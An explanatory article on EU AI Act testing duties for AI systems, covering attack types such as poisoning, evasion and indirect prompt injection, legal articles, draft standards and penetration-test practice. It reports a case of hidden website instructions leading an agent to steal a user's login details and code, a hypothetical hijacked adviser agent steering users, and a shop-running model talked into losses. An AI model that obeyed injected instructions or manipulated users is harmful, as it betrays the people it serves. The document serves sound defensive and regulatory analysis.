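# Penetration testing and adversarial testing as cybersecurity requirements for AI systems

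## AI systems, the attacks on them and the people the rules address

Penetration testing and adversarial testing both test how well an AI system withstands deliberate attack. In a penetration test, skilled testers try, with permission and within an agreed scope, to break into a system as a real attacker would. In adversarial testing, testers give an AI model or system inputs or conditions chosen to make it fail. Both now appear in laws, technical standards and official guidance on AI. Many of these documents relate to the European Union's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), whose Article 15 sets a cybersecurity requirement for AI systems in sensitive uses.

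### Model and system

An AI model is the trained part of an AI system, a mathematical object that turns an input into a prediction, a score or a piece of text. The system is the larger thing that people use. Under the legal definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions.

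For example, a system that screens applications for a public income-support grant might use two models. The main one is a scoring model, trained on several years of past applications and decisions, that estimates whether an applicant qualifies. The other is a language model from an outside supplier that summarises the letters and certificates applicants attach. The system also includes a web form for applicants, a screen for the case handler, software that checks each application against the tax register, and the servers and storage on which everything runs.

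The example is realistic. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, uses an automatic grant-award system as one of two running cases in its guide to cybersecurity under the Act. Such a system is also high-risk, because the European Commission's *Essential Services* page includes in that class any system that evaluates a person's eligibility for essential public benefits, even if it only makes a recommendation to a case handler. Classification depends on the system's role in the decision, so systems that use the same technology can be classified differently. A system that assesses companies' claims for reimbursement falls outside the essential-benefits category, and one that only summarises medical reports can escape the high-risk rules if a case handler must still review the relevant information in the reports.

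The difference between model and system has a practical consequence. The JRC's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, concluded from the draft Act that the cybersecurity requirement applies to the system as a whole and not directly to its components. A provider with an imperfect scoring model could therefore still comply by reducing the risk elsewhere, for instance by having a person check every large award. The JRC researchers added that this will not always work, and that for some high-risk systems built on new AI techniques compliance may not be feasible at all. (The final Act also places separate duties on the makers of general-purpose models, the kind that can serve many different applications.)

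### The main attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. For models like the scoring model, it separates training, when the model learns, from deployment, when it works on new cases. The table applies that approach to the grants system.

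| Attack | What the attacker touches | When | Harm in the grants system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data, or a pre-trained model | Training or a later update | The scoring model learns to favour or reject certain applicants, and nobody notices until it is in use. |
| Supply-chain compromise | Software, a model or hardware from a supplier | Any point from development to deployment | A hidden weakness enters the system inside a component that the provider trusts. |
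| Evasion | The input to a finished model | In use | An ineligible applicant receives a passing score. |
| Prompt injection | Material that the language model reads | In use | The case handler sees a false summary, or the system discloses private data. |
| Inversion | The model's outputs | In use | An outsider learns facts about past applicants from whose files the model learned. |
| Extraction | The model's outputs | In use | An outsider obtains a working copy of the model and can prepare other attacks on it in private. |
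| Denial of service | Computing resources | In use | Applications pile up while people wait for money they need. |

The rows overlap, since a tampered model from a supplier is both a poisoning attack and a supply-chain compromise, and Vassilev and colleagues list it under both. They call the prompt injection described here *indirect*, because the hostile instructions come from a document and not from the user, and they say its goal may be to stop the service, corrupt its output or expose private information. On inversion, they distinguish several privacy attacks. One of them, membership inference, reveals only whether a given record was in the training data, but in the grants system that would be enough to disclose that a particular person had once applied for income support.

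Documents also list different attacks. AESIA's list of main threats omits prompt injection but includes side-channel attacks, which draw on physical traces such as power consumption or response times. The agency warns that its list is not exhaustive. The meaning of "adversarial attack" also varies. AESIA uses the term for every threat on its list. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from one of Europe's three official standards bodies, defines it as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, which is roughly evasion. But the same standard's definitions also class data poisoning as a type of adversarial attack. A supplier who promises "testing against adversarial attacks" could therefore mean one row of the table or all seven.

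Researchers have demonstrated many of these attacks only in the laboratory, but attackers have used evasion in practice, sometimes in ways very close to the grants example. Vassilev and colleagues report that in the second half of 2020 ID.me, a face-recognition service that several US state agencies used to verify identity, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks and fraudulently claim pandemic unemployment benefits. This figure counts only the attempts the company caught, so it does not give a success rate. In a later case, according to US prosecutors, a man disguised in wigs got fake driving licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Attackers do not seem to need sophisticated mathematics. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and the attackers had relied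 on simple image edits.

### What the attacker knows

How hard an attack is depends partly on how much the attacker can see. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- **Black-box:** the attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the system but may be able to send it inputs and observe the results. An ordinary applicant for a grant is in this position.
- **Grey-box:** the attacker has part of the picture, such as the model's architecture (its general design) without its parameters (the numbers it learned), or data similar to the training data.
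- **White-box:** the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. A dishonest engineer might have it, and so might a tester to whom the provider has handed everything.

Black-box attacks are the most practical because they need only the interfaces open to normal users. White-box attacks require very strong assumptions, and researchers study them mainly to test systems against the strongest possible attacker.

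Keeping a model secret helps a defender less than one might expect. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box techniques can evade a classifier with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000. Attackers can also build a substitute model, develop an attack on it, and use that attack on the real target. The number of tries matters a good deal for the grants system. Someone who may file one application a year is far worse placed than someone with unlimited access to an online eligibility checker that runs on the same model.

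An attacker's knowledge of a system is also separate from their control over it. A person who can read the model file has white-box or grey-box knowledge, but can carry out a poisoning attack only if they can also change the file or the training data.

### Why ordinary software security is necessary but not enough

If someone steals an engineer's password to the store where the provider keeps its model files, they can copy the scoring model without querying it or, if the account allows changes, replace it with a tampered version. Any company with valuable files faces the risk of such a theft. AESIA says that unauthorised access is not itself an AI vulnerability, but that it opens the way to all the AI-specific attacks and can turn a black-box attacker into a grey-box or white-box one. The usual remedies apply, such as a second login step, narrow permissions and logs that someone reviews.

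Now suppose an applicant uploads a document with small alterations that lead the model to give a passing score. The applicant has a legitimate account, the web form works, the server is up to date, and the code does what its programmers intended. The weakness lies in what the model learned from its data, so there is no bug to patch.

There is no other dependable fix either. Some modern cryptography is mathematically proven to be secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, so developers adopt most defences because they appear to work. Researchers have since defeated many of these defences, and one team alone circumvented 13 published defences against evasion. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data, is more resilient, but it usually makes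 the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs.

Better passwords would not stop the attack through the altered document, nor would a hardened model prevent the use of a stolen password. Official documents tend to treat these two kinds of attack separately. The NIST taxonomy leaves conventional attacks on the surrounding platform to other taxonomies, and AESIA excludes general cybersecurity threats from its guide while reminding readers that they still have to deal with them. A developer who worked through only one kind of document would leave the system exposed to the other kind of attack.

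### Who the rules address

Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. If a software company builds the grants system and a regional government uses it, the company is the provider and the government is the deployer. If the government builds the system for its own use, it is both the provider and the deployer.

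A deployer can also become a provider without meaning to. The European Commission's *Article 25* page, which carries the text as amended in July 2026, lists three ways this can happen: putting one's own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying such a system, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An authority that adapted a general-purpose chatbot to decide who receives income support would become a provider in the third way. The original provider must then cooperate, which includes disclosing known limitations and giving technical access for testing and validation where relevant. It has no such duty if it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. In that case, the authority would have all the duties of a provider but no right under this rule to the access it might need for a serious test.

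A different paragraph of the same article covers component suppliers. The provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a model, tool or service for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. So the company behind the language model in the grants system could not avoid the duty by publishing the model under an open licence. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, describes real supply chains as often far more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed categories.

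ETSI uses other names for these roles. Its "Developers" can be providers under the Act, and its "System Operators" can be deployers, or providers if they change the system. ETSI also includes "Data Custodians", who control permissions for data and look after its integrity. The Act has no equivalent among its operators. In the grants example, the office that runs the tax register would be an obvious candidate for Data Custodian.

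In AESIA's guide, responsibility for protecting an AI system also depends on who runs it. A provider that offers the system as an online service takes on all the protective measures. If the deployer runs the system on its own servers or cloud account, the deployer takes on part of the work, and the provider has to supply adequate instructions for protecting the system.

### Laws, standards, guidance and codes

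The documents that mention testing differ greatly in legal force. The AI Act is binding on those within its scope, but its high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their starting date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

A harmonised standard turns legal requirements into technical specifications. European standards bodies write it at the Commission's request, and companies remain free to comply in some other way. Once the standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, a system that meets it has a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that public authorities then bear the burden of disproving compliance. The presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", according to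 artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* page.

No such shortcut exists yet for cybersecurity. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that a standard on quality management gained harmonised status on 14 October 2026, but Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, as still under development. *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), a notice from the German standards institute DIN, invited public comments on the draft until 15 July 2026.

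A published European standard is not automatically a harmonised one. ETSI adopted its baseline requirements as a European Standard in December 2025, but the document cites the AI Act only as background. It also has no annex matching its clauses to the Act's requirements, although the European Commission expects one in standards cited in the Official Journal. The standard's "shall" statements bind an organisation that wants to claim conformity with it or has promised conformity in a contract.

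Non-binding guidance is advice from a public body, such as AESIA's guide or the NIST taxonomy, which carries a notice that it has no force of law. A voluntary code is closer to a commitment, since a company chooses to follow it and can cite it. The main example is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission has endorsed as a way for model providers to meet their duties under the Act. Providers may rely on a code that has passed the official adequacy assessment, but the European Union's 2026 amendments describe such codes as having "limited legal effect" and providing no presumption of conformity.

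## What the EU AI Act requires, and whether it requires testing

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attack and lists the attacks that providers should guard against, but it mentions neither penetration testing nor adversarial testing. Article 9 requires providers to test their systems, but doesn't mention attacks. Together, and with support from Article 13, these articles give good grounds for concluding that a provider must test how well its system withstands attack. They do not specify which test to use, how much effort testers should make or what counts as a pass.

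### Robustness and cybersecurity in Article 15

The general rule on the European Commission's *Article 15* page is that providers must design and develop a high-risk system so that it reaches "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and performs consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle. Separate paragraphs then cover robustness and cybersecurity.

Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, both inside it and in its surroundings. Backup and fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must also deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. In the grants system, robustness would matter if the tax register went offline, or if a town hall's new scanner produced files unlike those in the training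 data.

Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires a system to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". For weaknesses specific to AI, they must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws".

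The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is more naturally read as including people who have permission to use a system but not to manipulate its results, such as an applicant who uploads an altered certificate through a legitimate account. The phrase better fits an outsider who breaks into the system, but the same paragraph lists adversarial examples, which ordinary users are well placed to submit.

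### The legal words and the technical ones

Engineers can easily misread Article 15 because "robustness" in machine learning can refer to both accidents and attacks. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) propose that the Act's "robustness" corresponds to non-adversarial robustness, a model's ability to cope with noise or a shift in its data. They match the Act's "cybersecurity" to adversarial robustness, a model's resistance to deliberately altered inputs. This second match is partial because cybersecurity in Article 15(5) also includes protection against unauthorised access, denial of service and theft of the model.

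Whether a disturbance is deliberate determines which paragraph of Article 15 applies, but the measurement can look the same in either case. Engineers often measure robustness by comparing a model's accuracy on ordinary test data with its accuracy on disturbed data. Suppose the scoring model correctly judges 94% of ordinary applications, 91% of those that came through a new scanner and 40% of those that a tester altered to deceive it. The 91% is evidence about Article 15(4), which covers accidental disturbances, and the 40% is evidence about Article 15(5), which covers deliberate ones. A provider that reported only "robustness testing: passed" might have tested only the effect of the scanner. The Act also leaves the choice of accuracy metric to the provider, and Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may look more robust under some metrics than under others.

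EU documents have classified resilience to attack inconsistently, sometimes as robustness and sometimes as cybersecurity. The 2019 ethics guidelines on which the Act builds placed it under "technical robustness and safety", and a 2020 Commission white paper still treated it as a matter of robustness. The Commission's 2021 draft of the Act was the first official document to move it to cybersecurity, but recital 27 of the final Act keeps the older usage. The EU's Cybersecurity Act defines cybersecurity broadly enough to include accidents, yet a certificate issued under it can count as compliance with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, to the extent that the certificate covers them.

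Nolte and colleagues also find undefined terms in the Act, some of which affect what a provider should test and how often. One is "lifecycle". Article 12 uses "lifetime" instead. The two words may be synonyms, or "lifetime" may mean the period of operation and "lifecycle" everything from the first design to decommissioning. The wider reading fits poorly with Article 2(8), which exempts systems still in development unless the provider tests them in real-world conditions. Lawmakers may have intended it anyway, so that providers would think about security during design as well as at release.

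"Consistent" performance is just as vague. Researchers often measure stability by the variance of a metric over time, and low variance could count as consistency. But some variation is unavoidable, and the Act sets no limit on it. One measurement cannot show variance, so a provider that tests only once, before launch, has no evidence of consistency. A provider that retrains its scoring model every year would need to repeat the same attacks after each retraining.

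Another difficulty is that the Act regulates systems, while most technical research concerns models. Article 15(5) mentions training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model separately. Nolte and colleagues conclude from this that a provider must assess each component individually and then combine the results. The JRC researchers emphasized the system as a whole. The two views are compatible if the results for components serve as evidence about the system, but they could lead to different test plans. A provider following the JRC researchers might test only whether a false claim gets past the scoring model and the case handler together, while one following Nolte and colleagues would also have to test the scoring model alone.

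Nolte and colleagues suggest a thought experiment in which the model is replaced with rules written by a person. If the weakness would disappear, it is specific to AI. In the grants system, the subtly altered document would probably lose its effect, but the engineer's stolen password would still work. The thought experiment roughly separates what adversarial testing covers from what a conventional penetration test covers. It is less useful for interpreting "model flaws", a term with no established technical meaning. Nolte and colleagues read it as any flaw that lets someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability.

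### The argument that testing is required

The case for an implied duty to test has four premises:

1. A high-risk system must be resilient to attack (Article 15).
2. The provider must test the system, and the testing must ensure that it meets a set of requirements that includes Article 15 (Article 9).
3. The technical documentation must demonstrate compliance and contain signed test reports (Article 11 and Annex IV).
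4. The provider must complete a conformity assessment, which relies on this documentation, before placing the system on the market (Article 43).

If all four hold, nobody can lawfully sell a high-risk system in the EU without first testing how well it resists attack. Courts have not had to decide this because the requirements do not apply yet.

The duty of resilience is not, by itself, strong evidence that the Act requires testing. Article 15 concerns how providers design and develop a system, and paragraph 5 calls for "technical solutions". A test is not a solution in that sense, so a provider could argue that careful design is enough. That argument is less convincing for machine learning, because engineers generally cannot prove that a design is secure, and a claim of resilience is weak evidence without testing.

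Providers can also appeal to proportionality. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity and solutions appropriate to the circumstances. Nolte and colleagues explain that nobody can foresee every attack or guarantee complete protection against even a known one, because attackers adapt. The appropriate level therefore depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and the provider has to balance it against the Act's other requirements. They also see a slightly lower standard for cybersecurity ("resilient") than for robustness ("as resilient as possible"), perhaps because a provider has more control over its own errors than over other people's attacks. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* similarly argues for adjusting controls, including cybersecurity controls, to the severity and uncertainty of the risk.

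Proportionality limits the duty by lowering the level of security required. A provider whose model scores a few applications a month on an isolated computer could reasonably do less than one that offers the public an online eligibility checker. But both still need to know how secure their systems are, because it is hard to see how a provider could judge its measures appropriate to the risk of evasion if it had no idea how easily evasion succeeds.

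Article 9 provides much firmer support for a testing requirement. According to paragraph 6 on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, testing must ensure that high-risk systems perform consistently and comply with "the requirements set out in this Section", which include those in Article 15. Paragraph 8 requires testing before the system goes on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider defines in advance.

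Testing under Article 9 is part of risk management, which may limit what a provider has to test. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, and it allows some risk to remain. A provider might therefore class a skilled attack as residual risk and leave it untested. However, the provider must judge the residual risk acceptable, and it can hardly do so without estimating that risk.

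Article 9 does not require testers to attack anything, and running the scoring model on last year's applications is also a test. But unless those applications include undetected fraud, they contain no documents altered to deceive the model. Good results on them cannot ensure compliance with Article 15(5), so the provider needs a test with hostile inputs or behaviour of some kind.

The term "probabilistic threshold" also suits adversarial testing better than penetration testing. In adversarial testing, a provider can decide beforehand that at most 2% of altered applications may get through, and then count how many do. A penetration test typically produces a list of ways into the system, and a single one may be enough to lose the whole database.

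The documentation rules support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Article 11 requires the technical documentation to demonstrate that a system complies, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what it must contain. For Spanish providers, AESIA's *Technical documentation guideline* explains how to structure it. Point 2(g) of the annex covers the testing procedures, the metrics for accuracy, robustness and compliance with other relevant requirements, and the test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. Cybersecurity has a separate entry, point 2(h), which reads in full "cybersecurity measures put in place".

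This layout could be read as not requiring cybersecurity testing, because accuracy and robustness come with metrics while cybersecurity comes with a list of measures. Article 15(2) similarly requires the Commission to encourage methods for measuring accuracy and robustness but does not mention cybersecurity. Annex IV also applies only "as applicable" to the system in question. On this reading, a provider could document its firewall, access rules and adversarial training without having to test them.

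Two passages support reading the Act as requiring cybersecurity testing. The "other relevant requirements" in point 2(g) include the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15(5). More importantly, Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity "against which the high-risk AI system has been tested and validated". That wording presupposes a cybersecurity test. An article about information for deployers is an odd place for a duty to test, but a provider that had not run such a test could not truthfully complete its instructions.

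Of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessor (a notified body) in the conformity assessment, according to the European Union's 2026 amendments. The provider of the grants system would carry out its own assessment, and no outsider would have to read its test reports before launch, though an authority could ask for them later. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, so in practice its testing may depend on what the standard requires.

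The argument therefore establishes a general duty to test against attack, based mainly on Articles 9 and 13, but not a method for doing so. One provider might run a few adversarial tests on its scoring model and a routine security check on its servers, while another might hire a red team for three months. An authority could not determine from these articles whether the first provider did enough.

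### Article 55 and general-purpose models

Article 55 of the Act does name adversarial testing. It applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, a status the Act presumes when training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) quotes the main duties. Paragraph 1(a) requires a provider to evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks. Paragraph 1(d) separately requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but doesn't name any test.

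Systemic risks are risks of large-scale harm to things like public health, security or fundamental rights. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice specifies four: harmful manipulation, loss of human control over the model, help with cyberattacks, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the language model in the grants system falls under Article 55, its supplier would have to test whether a malicious user could get dangerous help from it. Even an excellent result would not be evidence that the model is safe from theft from the supplier's servers, or that case summaries are safe from corruption by hidden instructions in a letter.

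The article ties adversarial testing to systemic risks and covers cybersecurity in a separate point. Its wording therefore does not quite support Nolte and colleagues, who describe the testing as something providers must do to ensure the cybersecurity of these models. The two do overlap, since Recital 115 lists the circumvention of safety measures among the threats that cybersecurity should address, and adversarial testers often attempt it. Still, a provider could complete all the testing in paragraph 1(a) without anyone trying to break into its data centre. Testing of that kind is covered by the voluntary Code of Practice, which calls for independent security testing and simulated attacks.

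Article 55 mentions "adversarial testing" and Article 15 does not, but this is not strong evidence that lawmakers deliberately left a testing requirement out of Article 15. The Commission's original draft had no rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them later in the negotiations. High-risk systems already had a testing duty in Article 9, but that article does not apply to general-purpose models, so the new chapter needed its own testing rule. By then, developers of large models commonly used the term "adversarial testing".

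The two articles may also set different standards of protection. Article 55 requires "adequate" cybersecurity and Article 15 an "appropriate" level, which could imply that only a minimum applies to general-purpose models. But Nolte and colleagues point out that the French, Spanish, German and Italian versions each use a single word for both, so the difference may be an accident of the English text. A clearer difference is that Article 55 contains no robustness requirement. It gives the language model's supplier no explicit duty to ensure the model copes with noisy or unfamiliar data, so the provider of the grants system would have to check that itself.

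### AI agents and the list of attacks

An AI agent pursues a goal through a series of actions, often using other software and with little human supervision. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 15's list of vulnerabilities is "not well-suited to AI agents". The list focuses on tampering with data, models or inputs at particular points, but an attacker who hijacks an agent may lead it through many steps that each look harmless.

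Some of their examples support the criticism better than others. In one, hidden instructions on a website led Google's Antigravity agent to steal a user's login details and code. Article 15 covers this indirect prompt injection reasonably well, because the website's text was an input designed to make the model err. Their hypothetical case of a hijacked financial adviser is harder to fit under the article. The agent keeps giving useful advice, but over weeks it steers the user's choices by stressing some facts and framing options in a certain way. A tester who examined one answer at a time could pass every answer and miss the attack.

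A milder version of the problem occurred when Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its office, and employees repeatedly talked it into steep discounts. A later version at the Wall Street Journal's offices lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. The shop was not a high-risk system, and the customers were using it normally. It is unclear whether such persuasion would count under Article 15 as an attack by "unauthorised third parties", an environmental "inconsistency" under the robustness paragraph, or neither.

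Article 9 requires providers to evaluate risks that may emerge under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and to keep reviewing risks using data gathered after release. Gardhouse and colleagues think this continuous process suits agents better than Article 15 does, because agents often fail only after deployment. Together, Article 9 and the general testing duty give providers reason to test an agent on whole tasks in which someone tries to mislead it.

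The answer is partial for several reasons. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, and some failures emerge from interactions that no provider foresaw. Providers must also evaluate the risks of misuse, but the requirement to adopt measures mentions only risks from intended use. A later paragraph on choosing measures refers to all the risks evaluated, which probably closes this gap. The provider of an agent also depends on the model's supplier to disclose what it knows. Many agents are not high-risk systems, so neither article applies to them.

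The 2026 amendments left Article 15's list unchanged. They recognise agents in a small way, by including "Agentic AI" among the technologies for which an outside assessor can seek official designation.

### The dates and the draft standard

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products because standards and national authorities were running late.

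Systems already in use have longer to comply. If at least one unit of a system was lawfully on the market or in service before the relevant date, the provider may keep supplying the same type and model until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. A government that put the grants system into service in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years before Article 15 applied, if its design did not change significantly.

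Article 15 may apply less fully to AI in products than it now appears. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt rules on where product law already gives equivalent or higher protection, and those rules can limit the application of Articles 9 to 15. The amendments also removed machinery from the Act's direct requirements. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

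The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the supporting standards by 30 April 2025. The quality management standard covers how a provider organises its work, so following it would not create a presumption that a system resists attack. The bodies sent the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, to their members for comment only in May 2026, and there is no final text yet.

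This delay can prevent manufacturers from assessing their own products' conformity. Some product laws allow self-assessment if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards. Under the amended Act, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or official common specifications, for all of the Act's high-risk requirements. Manufacturers cannot meet that condition without a standard or specification for cybersecurity.

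The free preview of prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), includes the table of contents, the scope and many of the definitions, but the detailed requirements are in the paid text. The standard is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately deals with a given vulnerability. Its structure closely follows Article 15(5), with separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each kind of attack in the article, as well as model flaws.

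It also has a full clause entitled "Verification and testing requirements", with these headings:

- life cycle triggers, which presumably set out when to test
- resistance to poisoning
- adversarial testing, including the choice of attacks, the design of the test and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge
- confidentiality testing
- testing for exploitation of the model or algorithm
- composite and red-team testing
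- acceptance criteria

The committee evidently thought that a standard for Article 15(5) needed tests. If the clause survives and the standard gains harmonised status, most providers will probably treat it as the answer to the question the Act leaves open. But standards are voluntary, and this one lets a provider replace a technique that is not "reasonably attainable" with another measure, provided it justifies the choice in its documentation. It is also unclear from the headings whether the acceptance criteria contain actual thresholds or leave those to the provider, as Article 9 does.

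Some of the draft's definitions would affect what the tests cover. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which is narrower than the Act's phrase about inputs designed to cause a mistake. A crude forgery that fools the scoring model might fit the Act's description but not the draft's, although the draft's definition of model evasion is broad enough to cover it. The draft treats poisoning more broadly than the Act does, because it includes tampering with data that a system retrieves while in use. It also defines direct and indirect prompt injection, which Article 15 does not mention.

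The draft standard prEN 18282 has no heading for penetration testing, which fits its scope. It covers only AI-specific security and leaves the conventional security of servers and networks to other standards. Article 15(5) is broader and covers "system vulnerabilities" in general. A provider that followed prEN 18282 would therefore gain a presumption of conformity for its defences against altered documents, but probably not for those against a stolen password.

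### The link to the Cyber Resilience Act

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/2847), covers much of conventional cybersecurity. It sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that companies supply on the EU market. Unlike Article 15, it expressly requires manufacturers to carry out "effective and regular tests and reviews" of a product's security, but it does not specifically require penetration testing or adversarial testing.

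Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system that meets that law's essential requirements counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements in Article 15. The European Union added the same rule to the AI Act in 2026, as Article 42(3), to make the connection between the two laws more visible. The rule applies only if the manufacturer's processes also comply, and only to the extent that the product's EU declaration of conformity covers what Article 15 requires. It does not cover the requirements for accuracy or robustness.

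The debate over whether the AI Act implies a testing requirement matters much less for products covered by both laws, because the manufacturer has to run regular security tests anyway. The remaining question is whether those tests include attacks on the model. A declaration based only on a search for ordinary software flaws would not cover data poisoning or adversarial examples, and the provider would still have to address those under Article 15.

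The link to the Cyber Resilience Act only modestly supports the view that Article 15 itself requires testing. Lawmakers accepted compliance with that Act, which requires regular tests, as sufficient for Article 15. This suggests that they had a similar level of protection in mind, but it doesn't make the Act's tests a condition for everyone else. A government that builds the grants system for its own use supplies nothing on the market and seems to fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, so its duty to test would have to come from the AI Act.

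## Penetration testing and what counts as a successful attack on an AI system

The AI Act does not mention penetration testing, so its definition has to come from professional guidance. A long-standing reference is NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), which was written for US federal agencies but which other organisations may use voluntarily. The guide defines penetration testing as security testing in which assessors imitate real attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network.

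Most penetration tests look for combinations of weaknesses. In the grants system, a public error message might reveal the upload software's version. A flaw in that version might expose a settings file, and the file might contain a password for the model store. Each weakness could look minor until someone used all three in a row.

Official definitions of penetration testing differ on what testers have to achieve. NIST's online glossary lists seven, taken from different documents. Several are about circumventing security features. One is about whether testers can exploit flaws to "compromise the application, its data, or its environment resources", and another is about how well a system resists active attempts to compromise its security. For a web server, an attack that succeeds under one definition usually succeeds under the others. For an AI system it may not, because it isn't obvious that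 a model's sound judgment is a security feature.

### From permission to retest

Scarfone and colleagues divide a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting, with reporting running alongside the other three.

During planning, before any testing begins, management approves the test in writing, and the testers and the organisation agree on a document called the rules of engagement. It lists the systems the testers may attack, the systems they must leave alone, the people involved, and the permitted tools and hours. It also covers how the testers will store and destroy what they find, and how to handle emergencies, such as a crashed server or the discovery that a real attacker is already inside. At a minimum, the leader of the test team and the organisation's senior management sign it. If another office runs the tax register that the grants system consults, the register belongs on the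 list of forbidden targets unless that office agrees to the test.

The organisation also decides how much to tell the testers. IEEE's *Penetration Testing* applies the same black-box, grey-box and white-box levels to testers as to attackers. A grey-box tester might receive an ordinary user's account. The organisation decides separately whether to tell its own IT staff about the test. Scarfone and colleagues call an announced test "white hat" and a secret one "black hat", terms that are easy to confuse with the box colours. A secret test shows everyday security more accurately, since staff haven't prepared for it, but it costs more and finds fewer weaknesses.

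Discovery begins with reconnaissance. The testers gather public information, work out which machines they can reach and what software those machines run, and compare the results with databases of known flaws and their own experience. They then try to exploit the flaws they find. A successful attempt often gives only partial access, so the testers return to discovery from their new position and look for the next step. They can agree to stop before doing damage, for example by showing that they could overwrite the scoring model without doing so.

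The final report describes the weaknesses, rates their risk and recommends repairs. Scarfone and colleagues want it to identify root causes as well, because one missing software update may point to a poor process for updating everything. The organisation should try each repair on a test copy first, then apply it and check that it worked. A retest can confirm the repair only if it repeats the original test exactly. Even an exact repeat is weak evidence for a model, because retraining may block the altered document that the testers used but leave the model open to a slightly different one.

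Testing a live system can break it or expose personal data. Testing a copy avoids that, but Scarfone and colleagues warn that copies usually differ from the live system in ways that hide weaknesses. The provider of the grants system would probably want to do most of the testing on a copy filled with invented applicants, and run a short, cautious test on the live system.

### Scans, code analysis and audits

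Providers sometimes use "penetration test" loosely for several cheaper activities. The table shows how they differ.

| Method | What happens | A typical finding in the grants system |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | A program compares the software and settings on each machine with a database of known flaws. | The upload server runs an outdated version. |
| Static code analysis (SAST) | A program examines code without running it. | The system depends on a machine-learning library with a known flaw. |
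| Dynamic analysis (DAST) | A program probes the application while it runs. | An ordinary account can open an administrator's page. |
| Compliance audit | An auditor compares claims, records and practices with a standard. | Nobody has recorded who may change the training data. |
| Penetration test | Skilled testers attack the system and combine the weaknesses they find. | The testers get from the public web form to the model store. |

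A scan identifies possible flaws, while a penetration test confirms a flaw by exploiting it. Scarfone and colleagues say that scanners produce many false alarms and rate each flaw separately, so an assessor may overlook several low-risk flaws that are serious in combination. But scans are quick and cheap enough to run often. The guide suggests that a yearly penetration test may be enough with regular scans in between.

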